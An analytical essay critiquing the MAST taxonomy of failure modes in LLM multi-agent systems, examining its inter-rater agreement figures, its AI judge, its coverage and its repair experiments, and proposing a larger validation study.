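The developers began by collecting at least 30 traces from each of five systems, more than 150 in total. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing code. In AG2, agents solved school mathematics problems together, and in AppWorld, they used simulated services such as email and a music player. Experts each spent over 20 hours open-coding the traces, continuing until further traces gave them no new insights.

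Three coders then tested the categories on five traces, and their kappa was only 0.24. They discussed the traces until they agreed on which failure modes each one contained, and they rewrote, merged, split, added and dropped categories as they went. Kappa was 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five.

The published taxonomy has 14 modes in three groups. Five are problems of system design, such as repeating steps; six are misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and three are problems of verification. An AI judge built on OpenAI's o1 model then applied the modes to a collection that grew to 1,642 traces from seven systems.

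The number of categories was still changing after the open coding. *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?* (Pan, Cemri and colleagues, 2025), an earlier workshop paper by the same team, described 18 modes in four groups, also based on five systems and more than 150 tasks. The later version may well be better, but reaching saturation hadn't settled how to divide the failures.

### Coverage

MAST's developers "do not claim exhaustive coverage", but they do claim balanced coverage, because the three groups account for 42%, 37% and 21% of the failures they found. The groups contain five, six and three modes, so the shares would be 36%, 43% and 21% if every mode were equally common. The balance therefore mostly reflects how many modes each group has.

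Some individual modes are much more common than others. The published percentages fit a total of 601 labels, of which 103 are for step repetition, three for disobeying a role and one for ignoring another agent's input. Traces like these contain too few examples of the rarest modes to show whether those modes are well defined.

The developers were probably still right to keep the rare modes. Ignoring another agent's input hardly occurred in the original traces, but it was one of the two dominant errors when *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs of agents that can consult a stronger model.

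MAST's developers also excluded inefficiency, to concentrate on whether agents complete the task correctly. In one AppWorld run they excluded, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs one at a time, although a single request could have fetched them all. Yet the developers define step repetition as needless repetition that may cause "delays or errors", so a coder could reasonably count the ten requests as step repetition.

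The developers later tested MAST on two systems they hadn't used to build it, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Few teams do this, but the test mainly measured whether coders agreed on which modes were present (kappa = 0.79). The developers also point out that the AI judge found MAST's modes in the new systems' traces. Neither result shows how much MAST missed, because the released labels are 14 yes/no answers per trace, with no place to record a failure that fits none of the modes.

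Li, Bahsoon and Chen looked for failures that MAST misses. They matched their own 65 failure types to MAST's modes and found that 63% of their 1,196 failures from GitHub belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. They then inspected 50 random failures individually and judged that 39 didn't fit MAST, compared with 33 according to the type-level matching.

Much of this gap comes from scope. MAST was meant for teams of agents, while the GitHub collection also includes single agents, broken outside services and infrastructure faults. All 14 MAST modes had a counterpart in the larger taxonomy, and MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. The exact size of the gap is also hard to determine, because the two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 failures, a kappa of only 0.32. Even deciding whether a failure fits MAST seems to be unreliable.

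### Agreement between people

The headline kappa of 0.88 equals the average of the second and third rounds, which scored 0.92 and 0.84. The paper's introduction attributes it to 15 traces, but the first round's five traces had a kappa of 0.24, and including them would lower the average to 0.67. Leaving them out was reasonable, because the developers rewrote the categories after that round. But the 0.88 is then based on ten traces, and readers could easily assume it describes all 150.

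*MAST* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) links to both the human labels and the AI judge's. The human labels cover 19 traces in four rounds, each using a different revision of the taxonomy, with 18, 17, 17 and 14 modes. This conflicts with the paper's account, in which the second and third rounds used the same final taxonomy. It also means that the 0.88 comes from versions with 17 modes.

Three rounds of five traces leave four for the last round, which was presumably the check on Magentic-One and OpenManus. If so, the only evidence that human coders agree on the published 14 modes is the kappa of 0.79, which is based on four traces, or 56 yes/no decisions per coder.

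The developers measured agreement on new traces each time and published the poor first result. This avoided the worst mistake, which would have been to report agreement on the traces they had just discussed. But the three coders had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements, and they may have developed a shared understanding that isn't in the written definitions, most of which are a single sentence.

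Each round had only five traces for 17 modes, so most modes can have occurred at most once or twice, and the average is weak evidence about any one mode.

### The AI judge

The developers tested the judge on the five traces from the third round. It reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 when its prompt included examples of the failure modes, and 89% and 0.58 when it didn't. They reported precision and recall too, and together the figures for the version with examples fit this table, which has 85 decisions because there were five traces and 17 modes:

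| | Experts: present | Experts: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 10 | 2 |
| Judge: absent | 3 | 70 |

The experts found only 13 failures in the five traces, so at least four of the 17 modes never appeared. A judge that always answered "absent" would have been right on 72 of the 85 decisions, or 85%. Kappa corrects for this, but its 95% interval would run from about 0.57 to 0.96 even if we treat the decisions as independent, which they aren't, because several concern the same trace.

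Without examples, the judge seems to have found eight of the 13 failures and raised four false alarms. So the improvement in kappa from 0.58 to 0.77 comes from four decisions. Examples probably help an AI judge, but this test is too small to show how much.

Nearly everything else the developers report about MAST depends on this judge, including how common each mode is and how the systems compare. *Ask Your Advisor* cites the 94% and the 0.77 as a reference point for its own labels, which had 87.5% exact agreement on the primary failure of each run. The two percentages aren't comparable, because choosing the same one of 14 labels is much harder than agreeing that most of them are absent.

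### Distinctness

The developers cite the low correlations between the three groups, from 0.17 to 0.32, as evidence that the groups are distinct. The judge assigned most of the labels used to calculate these correlations.

Random labels would pass this test more easily than MAST does, since on 200 traces each of their correlations would usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14. Attenuation could also hide some overlap. If each group's labels had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.32 would correspond to a true one of 0.64. But the judge may have raised the correlations, since a long, messy trace gives it more to mark in every group.

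A pooled kappa of 0.77 suggests that the judge's labels aren't just noise, so MAST's three groups probably don't all describe the same failure. But the most doubtful boundaries are between individual modes, including some within the same group.

The highest correlation between two modes was 0.63. The developers acknowledge that an AI judge might be confusing modes with similar symptoms. But a correlation this high can mean very little when modes are rare, so readers need the counts to interpret it. If one mode occurs in one run out of 200 and another occurs in three, a single shared run produces a correlation of 0.57.

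The developers' study of open-source models gives counts for two neighbouring modes, step repetition and being unaware of termination conditions. These are the judge's results, assuming the 400 traces were divided equally among the four combinations:

| Model and system | Step repetition | Unaware of termination conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ChatDev | 96 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| CodeLlama, ChatDev | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
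| CodeLlama, MetaGPT | 99 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Qwen, MetaGPT | 35 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

In the ChatDev runs, the two labels nearly always appear together, but labels this common would overlap about as much by chance. The last row is more useful because it shows that at least 32 runs had repeated steps without the termination problem, so the judge doesn't treat the two labels as synonyms. We don't know whether people would separate them in the same runs.

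Some of the developers' own examples also show how coders could disagree. In one, AG2 had to find how many people a woman said were at a concert, a number she had overstated. The agents instead worked out by how much she had overstated it, and the developers labelled this "task derailment". In another, the agents had to find how much John spent at a market. They found the right amount, then went on to answer how much money he had left. The developers labelled this both "task derailment" and "no or incomplete verification".

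Both teams answered a question nobody had asked, and a final check against the original question would have caught the mistake both times. It's hard to see why only one should get the verification label. The developers write that when a verifier merely misses a failure, MAST attributes the failure to its origin, but a coder still has to decide whether to label the missed check too.

### Which modes go with failure?

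The developers compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT to find out which modes matter most. They didn't tell the judge which runs had succeeded, which is better than asking it to explain a known failure. They concluded that information withholding and being unaware of termination conditions appear "almost exclusively in failed runs" and are likely to be critical.

They published only percentages. For ChatDev, these are all multiples of 10% in successful runs and 5% in failed ones, which fits 10 and 20 runs. The MetaGPT figures fit 12 and 18. Converting the percentages gives these counts:

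| Failure mode | ChatDev: 10 successes | ChatDev: 20 failures | MetaGPT: 12 successes | MetaGPT: 18 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information withholding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect verification | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Disobeyed task specification | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The claim about termination conditions is therefore based on two failed runs in each system, and the claim about withholding on one in each. If the labels were unrelated to success, there would still be about a 15% chance that all four termination cases came from failed runs, and about a 40% chance that both withholding cases did.

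MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification, which sounds like a fatal error, more often in its successful runs than in its failed ones. With so few runs, that may be chance too. The developers also note that verification failures are common in successful runs. That seems right, but the table is too small to rank the modes by danger.

A larger comparison would also have to account for task difficulty. When the developers ran AG2 on three benchmarks, the judge found 0.53 system design failures per trace on school mathematics and 1.19 on olympiad problems. In the same table, failures between agents were most common on school mathematics, at 1.33 per trace, but the developers describe them in the accompanying text as much less common there, so either the table or the text must be wrong.

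### The repair trials

The developers also tried to improve two of the systems. For AG2, they added a verification section to the prompt. Separately, they replaced the original pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. For ChatDev, they clarified the agents' roles so that only senior agents could end a discussion. They also tried having the agents repeat the work until the one playing chief technology officer approved it, up to a fixed limit.

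| Success rate | Original | New prompt | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 mathematics problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, same problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

The AG2 results are more convincing because the developers repeated each experiment six times. With GPT-4o, both changes beat the original (p = 0.03). This is the lowest p-value their test can give with six pairs of results, so each change probably helped in every repetition. With GPT-4, the new structure's small gain could easily be luck (p = 0.4), as the developers say.

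ChatDev's larger gains of 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points amount to three and five more programs out of 32. Even if the changes broke no program that had worked before, the usual paired test would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.06. The loop also gave the agents extra rounds of work, and the developers didn't test the original system with the same number of rounds.

Even a convincing gain would say little about MAST's categories, because nobody tried a remedy on failures it wasn't meant for.

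The new AG2 prompt also changed more than verification. It added a rule that agents should answer "None" if a problem lacked the information needed to solve it. In one of the developers' examples, AG2 kept working on an unsolvable problem about ribbon because one agent repeatedly told the other to continue. The improvement may have come partly from the new rule, which has more to do with knowing when to stop than with checking an answer.

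The judge labelled traces from before and after the changes, and failures fell across different modes. The developers see this as a sign that MAST can track improvements, and MAST can probably show that a system has improved overall. But if the modes needed different remedies, we would expect each remedy to reduce the mode it targeted more than the others. We would also see a general decline if the categories were irrelevant and the system had simply improved.

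The developers' suggested remedies don't separate the groups very well either. They include some form of verification for all three groups and redesigned conversation patterns for two.

### What later researchers did with MAST

Researchers quickly adopted MAST, often for systems unlike the original five. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, by researchers at IBM, uses it to describe how single agents fail when they investigate faults in computer services, for example by abandoning a plan or repeating a tool call. MAST works as a shared vocabulary here, but we can learn little about single agents from the original agreement figures, because single agents have no teammates and so cannot fail by ignoring them.

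*Ask Your Advisor* recognises this problem, warning that several modes can occur only if agents communicate, so a system whose agents talk less may have fewer of these failures only because they have fewer chances to occur. Anyone comparing two systems needs to report how much each system's agents communicate.

A mode can also change its meaning when agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* studies such agents and finds that some MAST modes apply in reverse, or describe an act that serves one person and fails another. For example, an agent that keeps its user's medical history from another user's agent is withholding information, but its user may want that.

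Nobody seems to have published an independent relabelling of MAST's traces with the 14 modes, although the data are public. The nearest substitute is the study by Luan and colleagues, whose four categories came from MAST. Kappa for agreement on the exact set of categories was 0.574 (95% interval 0.535 to 0.612), and all three coders chose the same set for only 280 of the 536 runs.

An exact match is a harder test than the one MAST's developers used. But agreement on the separate categories, a closer comparison, was also below 0.88, at 0.37 to 0.72. The tasks and definitions differed, so this doesn't prove that MAST's figure is too high. Still, it would be unwise for anyone labelling a new set of runs to assume they will also reach 0.88.

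Luan's three coders agreed more about where a run had gone wrong than about what to call the failure. All of them picked the same step in 396 of the 536 runs.

### A study that could settle it

The easiest useful step would be to have three coders who had no part in MAST label 600 failed runs, each of a different task, from current models and from systems that didn't shape the taxonomy. Each coder would work alone, using the published definitions. For each run, they would describe what went wrong in their own words, then mark any of the 14 modes that applied or "none of these", and say which failure came first.

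For a mode that occurs in one run out of ten, 600 runs would be enough to estimate a kappa of 0.7 to within about 0.1. Rarer modes such as information withholding would need extra runs. The AI judge could help find these, provided the coders also saw runs it hadn't flagged and didn't know which were which. The judge would label every run the coders labeled, so researchers could check its mistakes for each mode and each system. Most of the cost would be the coders' time if the judge cost roughly $1.80 per trace, as it did for MAST's developers.

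To test the remedies, the researchers would freeze the labels and keep adding runs until each of MAST's three groups had 200 in which it supplied the earliest failure. They would then rerun every one of the 600 tasks under five conditions, with the same budget of time and text:

- no change;
- a general instruction to review the work, without any failure categories;
- clearer roles and task requirements, aimed at system design failures;
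- a rule that agents must share what they know and ask for what they lack, aimed at misalignment between agents;
- a separate checker that tests the result against the original task, aimed at verification failures.

This would take 3,000 reruns. If the remedies repair between 20% and 35% of failures, the margin of error for the interaction between two groups and two remedies would be about 12 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large difference but not a small one.

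MAST's groups would be useful for choosing remedies only if the best remedy differed from group to group. If the general instruction worked as well as the targeted remedies, the earlier gains probably came from making agents recheck their work.

Researchers could use the same runs to test the most doubtful pair of modes. They would take runs labelled only "step repetition" and runs labelled only "unaware of termination conditions", and try two instructions on both groups, one to attempt something different and one to check whether the task is already finished.
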